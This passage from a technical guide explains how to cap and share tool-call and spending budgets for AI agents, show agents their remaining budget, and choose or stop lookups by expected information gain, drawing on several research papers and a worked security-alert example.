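Limiting both loops caps the number of lookups, but the cap can be surprisingly high because the limits multiply. Suppose the agent may make four lookups per attempt and five attempts per run, and the program that submits the alerts may restart the run three times. That allows four runs, so the maximum is 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 lookups. Three different people may set these limits, and each limit looks modest to the person who sets it.

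Calls can multiply even faster when agents start other agents. If every agent may make ten calls, and each call may start a child agent with its own ten, one level of agents allows 10 calls and two levels allow 10 + 100 = 110. Four levels allow 11,110, and five allow 111,110. Churchill describes the accounting agent's loop as "recursive", which may or may not mean that it started copies of itself. If it did, it could have reached 15,000 calls without any single agent exceeding a limit of ten.

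### One budget for a task and all its children

The remedy is to attach the loop budget to the task, so that every retry and child agent draws on the same total. Hou and colleagues ask framework developers to build in default budgets that carry over wherever one part of a program can restart another.

The harness gives each alert an ID, keeps one call counter for that ID, and passes the ID to everything it starts for that alert. If the budget is 12 calls and an agent makes two before starting three children, the agent and its children share the remaining ten. A retry continues from the current count instead of resetting it.

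Child agents often run at the same time, so two of them may each find one call left in the shared budget and both make it. To prevent this, the harness has to check the counter and subtract from it in a single operation. The exact price of a model call is also unknown beforehand, because it depends on the length of the reply. For a budget in dollars, the harness can set aside the highest possible price, based on the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply, and return the unused amount to the budget afterwards.

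A shared budget also lets one child use up everything before its siblings start. The harness can prevent that by giving each child its own limit, say five calls out of the ten. These limits can add up to more than the total because the shared counter still enforces the total. Reserving enough of the budget for one final model call also makes sense, so that the run can end in a referral instead of an error.

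### Limits by tool, task, time and money

The accounting incident shows how differently the various kinds of limit can perform. The table assumes exactly 15,000 calls, spread evenly over one hour and costing $50,000 in total.

| Limit | Time until the agent stops | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per task | 7 seconds | $100 |
| 200 calls per task | 48 seconds | about $670 |
| 10 minutes per task | 10 minutes | about $8,300 |
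| 1 hour per task | No effect | $50,000 |

A time limit protects poorly against an agent that makes many calls a second. It is the right limit for a tool that hangs, because an agent waiting for a reply makes no new calls and adds nothing to the bill, so a cap on calls or spending would not stop it.

Limiting calls to each tool helps protect the service behind it from too many requests. Five of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed could use up an outside service's request quota, and the service may then block the company's other programs as well. For the clerk's alert, a limit of one reputation lookup per address, counted across all reputation services, would have prevented the second check but not the search for the address's registration. An agent with 20 tools and a limit of three calls on each can still make 60 calls, so the whole task also needs a limit.

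A limit on tool calls for the whole task is the simplest to understand, but it doesn't count model calls that request no tool. Most of the extra model calls in Jewitt's comparison at Elastic requested no tool. A tool-call limit also treats a lookup that costs a fraction of a cent the same as a call that costs $3. A harness should count both model calls and tool calls, which is easy to do.

A limit set in money is closest to what a company cares about, provided that it stops the agent. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent run by Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software firm Maxio, spent $1,000 over a weekend. According to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, the agent paid from an account that charged another $1,000 to Jenkins's card whenever it ran out. Churchill points out that such an account isn't a budget, because reaching zero triggers a payment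 instead of stopping the agent. Jenkins thinks the agent's work is worth an occasional surprise bill of this size, so this wasn't necessarily a no-progress loop.

The weekend agent also shows why a limit on the rate of spending can't replace a limit on the total. Over 48 hours, $1,000 is about $21 an hour, while the accounting agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour. An alarm set at $500 an hour would have caught the accounting agent within a minute or so but missed Jenkins's.

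Many companies rely on spending alerts from their cloud provider, which arrive too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the activity log records a model call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. Automatic budget actions must wait for the billing data to refresh. After a thief used stolen cloud credentials to run up $14,000 in charges, a practitioner calculated that the thief could have spent it all before such an action took effect.

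InfoQ recommends alerts based on the activity log instead. These are much better for catching agents that overspend slowly, but at the accounting agent's pace, a five-minute delay still costs about $4,200. The harness can keep a running total from each model call's token count and the provider's prices, without waiting for either record, and block the next call. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents already offers a spending limit per run. For other paid services, the developer has to supply the prices.

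A limit meant to stop a runaway agent should be well above the number of calls the hardest legitimate task needs, which a team can find in its logs. A limit set close to the typical number of calls to prevent waste can easily stop legitimate work before it finishes. Elastic's forensics agent made 14–19 model calls despite a cap of 12 in its instructions. If the harness had enforced that cap on model calls without telling the agent how many remained, the run would have stopped at the twelfth call, probably before the agent had written its verdict.

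## Showing agents how many tool calls they have left

An agent can't save its last call for an answer if it doesn't know how many calls it has left. The obvious remedy is to show the remaining budget in the conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on agents that search the web in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. It raised accuracy, apparently because some agents finished before the limit cut them off and others no longer gave up too early.

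### A limit for each tool and one price for everything

The agent has two tools. A search returns a list of results with short snippets, and a page visit returns the full text of one page. Each tool *i* has its own limit, *b*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is the number of calls the agent actually makes to it. The aim is to answer the largest possible share of questions correctly while keeping

*c*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool and every question.

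Because the limit applies to each question separately, an agent that has ten calls left after an easy question can't use them on a hard one.

The limits count calls, but the bill also includes tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore work out the combined cost of each question afterwards:

cost = price of all tokens + Σ *c*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ

Here *P*ᵢ is the price of one call, set at 0.1 cents for both tools. Tokens are charged at the provider's rates, including the lower rate for cached tokens. In one set of runs, the agent averaged 14.24 searches and 1.36 page visits per question. These calls cost about 1.6 cents out of a total of 9.9, and tokens accounted for the remaining 84%. An extra search is expensive mainly because the model has to read the results.

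### Ten visible calls against a hundred hidden ones

The Budget Tracker, as Liu and colleagues call it, adds a short message after each tool result. The message gives the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The agent's instructions also include advice for each stage of the budget:

| Budget left | Searches | Page visits |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries at once | Up to 2–3 |
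| 30–70% | 2–3 more precise queries | 1–2 that fill important gaps |
| 10–30% | One narrow query | At most one |
| Under 10% | One, only if essential | One, only if essential |

If the agent is still uncertain and has no calls left, it should reply "None".

The main comparison uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer.

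| Limit per tool | Budget message | Correct | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

With a visible budget of 10 searches, the agent was as accurate as it had been with a limit of 100 and no message, and it cost 31.3% less. The agent had used only 14 searches when 100 were available, and the visible budget reduced that number by 40%. Liu and colleagues describe this as matching the result with a tenth of the budget, where "a tenth" refers to the limit rather than the number of searches made.

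The message also looks less economical when compared with the plain agent at the same limit of 10, since it raised cost by 31% and accuracy by 2.5 points. Dividing cost by accuracy gives 53 cents per correct answer with the message, 50 cents without it, and 79 cents for the plain agent with a limit of 100. The low cost per correct answer therefore comes from the tight limit, and the message produced more correct answers at about the same cost each.

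Part of the reason may be that the agent read more pages, since search snippets often lack the detail needed to answer a question. It made 12.9 page visits per 100 searches with the message and 9.6 with the limit of 100 but no message.

The message can also help when the agent isn't close to its limit. With a limit of 100 searches, it raised the accuracy of a plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent from 12.6% to 14.6%. No run of the plain agent had used up its searches, so avoiding a cut-off can't explain the gain. Liu and colleagues found that the plain agent often stopped with most of its budget unused because it had a plausible answer or concluded that it was stuck. Across three models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose with the message in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, though some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

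The gain is much larger when the limit is tight. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash 500 programming tasks with a limit of 50 calls. It solved 36.8% without the message and 55.4% with it. It used about 46 calls per task in both cases, so many of the runs without the message must have reached the limit with the work unfinished. With a limit of 60 and no message, it solved 53.2%, so the message helped slightly more than ten extra calls did. At a limit of 70, the gain from the message shrank to 7 points.

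### What a counter leaves out

A counter shows an agent how much budget remains, but not how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate the work left. They recorded runs without telling the agent of any limit, then replayed each one up to each step and showed the model how much it had used so far. The model had to estimate a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible.

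All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, in all four kinds of task. On runs that failed, they mostly predicted success even after spending 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. Ending a run when the model labelled it impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

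Some models run out of turns even when they can see the counter. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming contest between models, shows each agent its steps and spending after every action, with limits of 30 turns and $1 per round. Almost no agents reached the spending limit, but some models often used up their turns. The Budget Tracker's stage-by-stage advice may therefore be important. Liu and colleagues added the advice and the counter together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

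### A method that continues, changes direction or stops

Liu and colleagues built a fuller method, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), around the same message. It works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question into broad ones, which help to find candidates, and narrow ones, which help to check them. It starts with the broad ones.
2. It keeps a checklist of steps and what each has cost. Failed steps stay on the list so that it doesn't repeat them.
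3. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks every clue and marks it as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
4. The same prompt then chooses what to do. "Success" means that the answer satisfies every clue. "Continue" means that a few clues remain unverified, the approach is promising and the budget allows more work on it. "Pivot" means changing direction, because the approach has failed or the remaining budget is too small to repair it.
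5. After a decision to continue or pivot, the prompt also writes a summary of what the agent found and why it failed, which can replace the longer history.

The same evidence can therefore lead to different decisions. An agent with two unverified clues and 40 searches left should continue, but with three searches left it should give up on that approach.

In its full form, BATS continues even after a success, storing the answer and starting a new attempt until one of the budgets runs out. It then uses another prompt to pick the best stored answer. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that stops at the first verified answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 calls per tool. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and HLE-Search is a set of expert questions that require searching.

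| Method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| BATS, ending at the first verified answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| BATS, continuing until a budget runs out | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

Full BATS nearly doubled the plain agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, but it made 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, 11 times as much as the plain agent. Liu and colleagues also compared it with the simpler method of running the plain agent repeatedly on the same budget and taking the most common answer. BATS was more accurate at every budget they tried. On the Chinese questions, its first verified attempt reached 37% accuracy for about $0.23, while repeated runs cost more than $0.50 for a similar result.

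On BrowseComp, the check on proposed answers contributed more than the planning. The score of the version that ends early fell from 18.7% to 15.4% without the check and to 17.0% without the planning.

The checking prompt also includes the assumption that an answer exists, which is reasonable for a benchmark but not for the payroll clerk's alert. If BATS had most of its budget left, it would mark the clerk's approval of the login as impossible to verify and then continue. To use BATS for alerts, a team would have to add referral as a fourth decision.

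### Warnings that begin at 65% of the budget

A harness can send the agent a message only when a run is unusually long, instead of showing a running count. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in an agent from the Chinese company Baidu that answers questions about videos. The agent has more than 60 tools, including ones that transcribe speech or read a scoreboard. In a typical bad run, it makes near-identical calls whose useless results fill its context and make its next plan worse.

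The harness allows 125 steps, which is about 42 tool calls because each call takes roughly three steps. It has two safeguards:

- **Warnings.** The agent receives one message each at 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit, or after about 27, 33 and 38 tool calls. Each message reports how many calls remain. It tells the agent to stop checking things twice, settle conflicting evidence by majority and commit to an answer.
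- **A forced answer.** When the remaining steps can't cover another tool call, the harness disables the tools and the model has to reply in text.

Whether an agent looped depended strongly on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, every run on five benchmarks ended in an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro left some questions unanswered, and the researchers collected 217 of these as a stress test. A third model, Kimi-K2.6, answered 185 of them even without warnings. A team that changes its model should therefore remeasure how often its agent loops.

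| Kimi-K2.6 on 217 loop-prone questions | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without an answer | 14.7% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Average tokens | 47,500 | 42,000 |

Accuracy rose by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.3 to 15.2), from 76 correct answers to 95, and token use fell by about 12%. Runs without an answer fell from 32 to none, and Yang, Duan and colleagues link most of the accuracy gain to those 32 runs. If the agent had answered those 32 questions as accurately as the other 185, it would have got about 13 right. The remaining six or so extra correct answers could come from better decisions in other long runs or from chance, since the researchers ran each condition only once.

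The comparison doesn't isolate the warnings either. With the warnings off, 29 runs reached the limit without an answer, which shouldn't have happened if the forced answer had been working in both conditions. The researchers credit the forced answer with ending such failures in one test and the warnings in another. A harness can use both, and the forced answer doesn't depend on how the model responds to warnings.

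### Finishing in time is not the same as stopping on the evidence

These gains are compatible with the broken-tool experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues found that a stated budget moved small models' answers to the deadline. An agent can finish in time without basing its decision to stop on the evidence, and vice versa.

Suppose an agent working on the clerk's alert can see a limit of 20 lookups. It makes 18 and then refers the case, staying within the limit even though 16 of its lookups added nothing. Another agent can't see the limit and is investigating a complicated break-in, where each of its first 20 lookups reveals another affected machine. It is right to continue after each one, but the harness then cuts it off before it can write a report.

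A benchmark that counts an unanswered question as wrong rewards finishing in time, so the first agent would score well on it and the second would fail. Liu and colleagues report this kind of accuracy, as do the video researchers, so their results show that budget messages help agents deliver an answer, but not that the agents stopped because the evidence was sufficient.

Changing the limit partly shows what the agents respond to. When the budget doubled, two of the small models with the broken tool made about twice as many calls. Raising the video agent's limit from 75 to 150 steps increased its average token use by only 19%. Most of the video agent's runs end before the first warning, so the deadline affects only the long ones. The shorter runs may stop for good or bad reasons.

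A team that sorts alerts should also change the advice that comes with the counter. Recommending three to five varied queries while the budget is high makes sense when the answer is somewhere on the web, but on the clerk's alert it would encourage a third and fourth reputation check. It would be better to tell the agent to name the open question before each lookup and to use the counter only to decide when to start writing the report.

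### Choosing the limit from logged runs

A team can choose a limit from its own logs. It first runs the agent on past alerts with a very high limit, and analysts mark which cases the agent solved, counting a justified referral as solved. The team then records how many calls each solved case took.

In this invented example, the team ran the agent on 250 alerts with a limit of 40 calls per alert. The agent solved 200 of them, and on the other 50 it searched until it reached the limit.

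| Calls taken | Solved cases | Limit at the top of this range | Solved cases cut off | Extra calls per additional case solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 70 | 4 | 65% | 14 |
| 5–8 | 74 | 8 | 28% | 10 |
| 9–12 | 32 | 12 | 12% | 13 |
| 13–16 | 14 | 16 | 5% | 21 |
| 17–20 | 6 | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 30 | 0.5% | 180 |
| 31–40 | 1 | 40 | 0% | 510 |

The last column shows how many extra calls each additional solved case takes when the limit is raised by one row. For simplicity, it assumes that every solved case used the highest number of calls in its range. Raising the limit from 16 to 20 lets the agent solve six more cases. But ten solved cases and all 50 unsolved ones are still running after call 16, and each makes up to four more calls. That is 60 × 4 = 240 calls, or 40 for each additional solved case.

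The right limit depends on the cost of cutting the agent off. Suppose an analyst then has to take over the case, which costs $7 of working time. If a call costs 2 cents, raising the limit from 20 to 30 calls costs $3.60 for each additional case the agent finishes, which is worth it, but raising it from 30 to 40 costs $10.20 and isn't. If a call costs 25 cents, the limit should be 16, because the next increase costs $10 per additional case.

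The team should count solved cases because many runs that hit a limit would have failed anyway. With a limit of 30 searches, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, reached the limit in 42.8% of its BrowseComp runs. Raising the limit to 100 cut that to 2.6% but raised accuracy only from 9.0% to 10.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the 30-search limit in only 9.2% of runs, so the two models need separate calculations.

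Such a table is exact only if the agent can't see the limit. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that complete logs are enough to evaluate a rule that only ends a run, because the agent behaves identically up to that point. A budget message changes the agent's behaviour, so the team has to run the cases again.

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, studied hidden and visible turn limits on 100 programming tasks. They set the limit at the 75th percentile of turns used in each model's unlimited runs, so three quarters of those runs had stayed within it. They calculated the effect of a hidden limit from the logs, then ran the agents again with a reminder of the turns left.

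| Model | Solved without a limit | Hidden limit | Limit with reminder | Cost saved with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 63% | 71% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 54% | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 54% | 57% | 38% |

The agents would have lost eight to twelve points under a hidden limit, and they recovered between three and eleven of those points with the reminder. The comparison probably overstates the reminder's benefit, because Gao and Peng allowed up to three attempts when a run produced no code, while the calculation from the logs counted every overrun as a final failure. A visible limit can still be far too low. With the limit set at the 25th percentile, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 26% of the tasks even with the reminder.

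The accuracy lost to a limit also depends on whether the harness keeps unfinished work. Yang, Xue and colleagues applied a hidden limit at the 75th percentile to logged runs of Qwen3.6-27B. The limit saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered accuracy by 8–16 points when the harness discarded unfinished work. When the harness instead submitted whatever code the agent had written so far, accuracy fell by at most 4.3 points for the same saving. This is a further reason to reserve a final model call for the report.

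Gao and Peng also tried a lower first limit, at the median, with a single extension to the 75th percentile for agents that hadn't finished. This cost 12–24% less than giving the full allowance at the start, and the number of solved tasks changed by no more than two. Both approaches had the same maximum number of turns, so the saving probably came from the earlier deadline leading agents to finish sooner. In the invented example, the agent could see a limit of 12 calls and receive eight more if it names a lookup that could still change the verdict.

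A log is also an imperfect record of how many calls each case needs. If the team recorded it under a limit of 20, it can't show which cases would have needed 30. It includes wasted calls, so a case that took 12 may have needed only five. The 2% of solved cases that a limit of 20 cuts off may also be unusual. A break-in that spreads across several machines takes more lookups than a false alarm, so the team should read those four cases before it accepts the limit.

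## Choosing and stopping tool calls by expected information gain

A useless lookup counts toward a call limit just as much as a decisive one. To tell them apart in advance, an agent or its harness has to consider what a call might return and how much each result would change the assessment of the case. Expected information gain measures this. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 for comparing scientific experiments, and it applies to tool calls in the same way.

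### Measuring a lookup in bits

The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, its entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when both possibilities are equally likely, 0.72 bits when the chance of an attack is 20%, and 0 when the agent is certain.

Suppose the agent can check an address in a threat feed, a list of addresses that other organisations have linked to attacks. The feed flags 80% of attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts like this one, 200 are attacks and 800 are harmless, which gives these results:

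| Result | Alerts | Attacks among them | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 240 | 160 (66.7%) | 0.918 bits |
| Clean | 760 | 40 (5.3%) | 0.297 bits |

Expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the call:

0.722 − (0.24 × 0.918 + 0.76 × 0.297) ≈ 0.28 bits

A flag leaves the agent less certain than before, because 67% is closer to 50% than 20% is. The gain from that result is −0.20 bits, even though the flag is important. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) distinguishes this realised gain, which can be negative, from the expected gain, which can't be negative if the agent updates its estimates consistently.

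Suppose a second feed copies its entries from the first. Once the agent has seen the first result, it can predict the second with certainty, so checking the second feed doesn't change its estimate and the gain is 0. A second feed with the same hit rates but independent errors would add 0.16 bits on average (0.35 after a flag and 0.09 after a clean result). The same lookup can therefore be useful at one point in a case but not at another, so the agent has to recalculate the gain after every result.

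### A lookup can be informative and worthless

Learning more about an alert may not change what the agent does with it. Value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, measures how much the information improves the decision rather than how much the agent learns.

Suppose a human review counts as a loss of 5 units and a missed attack as a loss of 100. Assume for now that a review always catches an attack and that closing a harmless alert loses nothing. The expected loss from closing an alert is then 100 times the chance of an attack, while the loss from referring it to a human is always 5.

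| | Chance of an attack | Closing, if a miss costs 100 | Closing, if a miss costs 50 | Referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lookup | 20% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| After a flag | 66.7% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 5 |
| After a clean result | 5.3% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5 |

If a miss costs 100, referring is cheaper in every row, so the agent would refer the alert whatever the feed returned, and the lookup is worth 0. If a miss costs 50, closing is cheaper after a clean result. The average cost is then 0.24 × 5 + 0.76 × 2.63 = 3.2 with the lookup and 5 without it, so the lookup is worth 1.8. The information gain is 0.28 bits in both cases.

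The comparison also gives a general threshold for referral. With review cost *R* and miss cost *M*, the agent should refer when *p* × *M* is greater than *R*, or

*p* > *R* / *M*

That is 5% if a miss costs 100 and 10% if it costs 50.

The lookup is worth 0 in the first case because a clean result leaves the chance of an attack at 5.3%, just above the threshold. This also assumes that review catches every attack. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of attacks, referring costs *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*M*, and the threshold rises to *R*/(*cM*). With reviewers who catch 90%, the threshold is 5.6%, so a clean result is enough to close the alert and the lookup is worth 0.2. By this arithmetic, closing more alerts is justified when reviewers are tired and miss more attacks, but improving the reviews may be the better response.

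The same numbers put a ceiling on the loop budget. If the agent knew for certain which alerts were attacks, it would refer only those, at an average cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1 instead of 5, so no series of lookups can be worth more than 4. Whenever the agent would otherwise refer the case, lookups can save at most the cost of the review, so it shouldn't spend more than that on them. With the $7 review from the earlier example of choosing a limit, the ceiling for this alert would be $5.60, or 22 calls at 25 cents each.

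*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to decide when an agent should interrupt its user with a question. The agent asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the effort for the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule matched or beat confidence thresholds the researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

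### Wald's test, and what copied evidence does to it

A team that can't estimate the loss from a missed attack may still be able to say how often it would accept a wrong verdict. Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, starts from such error rates. It measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, how many times more often a result occurs in attacks than in harmless alerts. A flag from the feed has a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a clean result has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The agent multiplies the ratios of independent results and continues until the product crosses one of two thresholds.

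If the team accepts a 5% error rate in each direction, the upper threshold is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.

| Results so far | Likelihood ratio | What the test prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8 | Continue |
| Two independent flags | 64 | Stop and treat as an attack |
| Flags from two copied feeds | 8 | Continue |
| One flag and one independent clean result | 1.8 | Continue |
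| Two independent clean results | 0.049 | Stop and close |

Two independent lookups are enough to end the test for 68% of attacks and 82% of harmless alerts.

Copied feeds can cause two opposite errors. If an agent multiplies their ratios, it gets 64 and stops, although the correct ratio is still 8. If it recognises the copy, it stays at 8, and it can keep querying forever without reaching either threshold when its remaining tools are all copies too. Wald's test therefore doesn't bound the loop by itself and needs a call limit as well. A case that reaches the limit while still between the two thresholds is a good candidate for referral.

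The thresholds also don't account for how common attacks are. If only one alert in 100 is an attack, a ratio of 19 still leaves the chance of an attack at 16%. A team that knows its costs can use them to set the threshold for closing instead. If the chance of an attack starts at 20%, it takes a ratio of 0.21 to bring it down to the 5% referral threshold. A single clean result has a ratio of 0.22, which leaves the chance just above 5%.

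### Asking the model for the probabilities

All these calculations depend on knowing how often the feed is right, but nobody has such figures for most questions an agent faces. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the language model's own predictions. Its main test is the game 20 Questions, in which the model has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking yes-or-no questions.

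They compute the gain in an equivalent form, as the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the truth were known. For the threat feed, this gives 0.795 − 0.520 = 0.275 bits, as before. This form suits language models because it requires probabilities only for the possible answers, here "yes" and "no", not for every animal in the world.

Each turn has five steps:

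1. The model lists varied candidates for the hidden item. The program removes any that contradict earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For every candidate and question, the program reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer, and calculates the gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the history.

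Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the third step with invented numbers for a game in which the model already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the person were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

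The first question is like the second reputation check on the payroll clerk's alert, because earlier answers already settle it. The last question looks informative because its answer is hard to predict, but the answer would be just as hard to predict for someone who knew who the person was.

Earlier methods left out the second term. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, for example, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) assume that each candidate determines the answer to every question, so the best yes-or-no question splits the candidates in half. This approximation is good when the candidates are animals but poor for enrichment tools, which often return a clean result for an attack.

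Over all the setups, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model for its next question. The results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, show which parts of the method mattered:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks its own question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasons first, then asks | 62% | 63% | 49% |
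| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without the second term | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM's candidates and questions, but the model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without filtering the candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last two rows matter most for agents. When the model saw the same questions and had to judge which was most informative, most of the advantage disappeared. When the program calculated the gain from the model's unfiltered beliefs, GPT-4o did worse on two of the three sets than with no calculation. An exact formula can't correct bad estimates, and Choudhury and colleagues found that the model kept naming candidates that earlier answers had ruled out and became too confident too soon, especially as the history grew.

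In a second test, the model had five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films. The improvement was smaller, probably because it is harder to predict how a person with a given taste will answer. An agent also has to decide when to stop. BED-LLM chooses the next question but assigns no penalty to asking it, so in the 20-question test it continues until only one candidate is left or the questions run out.

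### Training the skill into the model

Estimating the gain at every turn takes many model calls. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, instead do the calculation during training and reward the model for asking questions with a high gain. Their 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate at 20 Questions. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model. Both trained models did better than BED-LLM on animals, but neither did on plants, and they cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run.

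The information reward wasn't enough by itself because it gives no credit for finishing. The untrained model rarely guessed, so Hartmann and colleagues first rewarded it only for naming the hidden item, with a penalty for each further question, and added the information reward later. Part of the later improvement therefore comes from learning to commit to an answer.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a conventional program that calculates probabilities and gains. Imitating the program's questions was enough to raise the model's success rate from 0% to 93% on a task that involved working out three hidden logic circuits from 18 test results. In film recommendation, models that had learned only the questions gathered much of the information but failed to turn it into a good recommendation. They improved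 substantially when they also learned to write down the program's current estimates before acting.

The skill didn't carry over to a kind of task that wasn't in the training, so an agent trained on circuits and films would probably have to learn it again for alerts. Hartmann and colleagues report some transfer from 20 Questions to medical diagnosis, but only for the smaller of their two models.

### Two and a half times the information

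Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested the idea on evidence from real biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026). Each task started with a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model could reveal the results of up to 16 related experiments, one at a time, in an order it chose. There were 512 tasks in each of three areas of biology.

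The researchers trained two models. Ibis0 estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the second model generates possible outcomes of an experiment. Ibis0's training penalised the squared difference between its estimate and the truth, which rewards well-calibrated probabilities. To value an experiment, their program generates one favourable and one unfavourable outcome with the second model, uses Ibis0 to update the estimate for each, and averages the remaining entropy, weighted by each outcome's probability. This takes five model calls per experiment, or 80 to compare all 16.

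| How the first experiment was chosen | Average information gained |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 bits |
| By prompting a model to choose (best result) | 0.062 bits |
| By calculated gain, with real outcomes from other experiments | 0.131 bits |
| By calculated gain, with imagined outcomes | 0.155 bits |

The result of 0.155 is 2.5 times the best result from the prompted models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the researchers only prompted it to choose. As with BED-LLM, the advantage appeared only when a program did the calculation.

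The factor of 2.5 probably overstates the method's advantage, because the method picks experiments using Ibis0's beliefs and a version of Ibis0 also measured how much information every choice had brought. On a measure closer to the practical aim, how quickly belief in the correct conclusion rose, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5. In one of the three areas, its information gain was no better than that of the strongest prompted models. Igoe and colleagues also assume that all experiments cost the same, so their method ranks experiments but can't determine when the next one is no longer worth running.

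### Subtracting a price in points from a gain in bits

An agent can stop calling tools when no available call is expected to gain enough information to justify the time or other resources it uses. In *Cognitive Friction*, Di Gioia (2026) tests such a rule in simulations, including one of a security team that has to identify one of five threats while the damage spreads. A quick scan takes 4 units of time and a full forensic examination takes 60. An agent that always chose the tool with the highest gain per call, regardless of time, took an average of 150 units. An agent with the rule used quick scans and finished in 9.5 units. Both identified the threat correctly every time.

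Most of this advantage comes from choosing the cheaper tool. In a medical version of the simulation, Di Gioia kept the expensive choice of tool and added only a rule for stopping at a set level of uncertainty. The patient's final condition improved by 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 36 for the full method. The simulated agents also knew the exact probabilities, since no language model was involved.

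A small test with GPT-4.1 was less encouraging. The model had to answer 60 questions about an invented world described in 25 short documents, so it couldn't know any answer without searching. To measure uncertainty, the program sampled five answers and calculated their entropy, or how much they varied. It allowed a search only if the search would reduce this entropy by more than 1. The model earned 10 points for each correct answer, and lost 10 for each wrong one and 1 for each search.

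| Policy | Searches per question | Correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 0% | −10.00 |
| Always search once | 1 | 81.7% | +5.33 |
| Search if the gain exceeds the cost | 0.63 | 50.0% | +2.20 |

The rule did worse than always searching. It also let the program decline to answer. The program declined 28% of the questions but still gave 13 wrong answers, compared with 11 under the policy that always searched.

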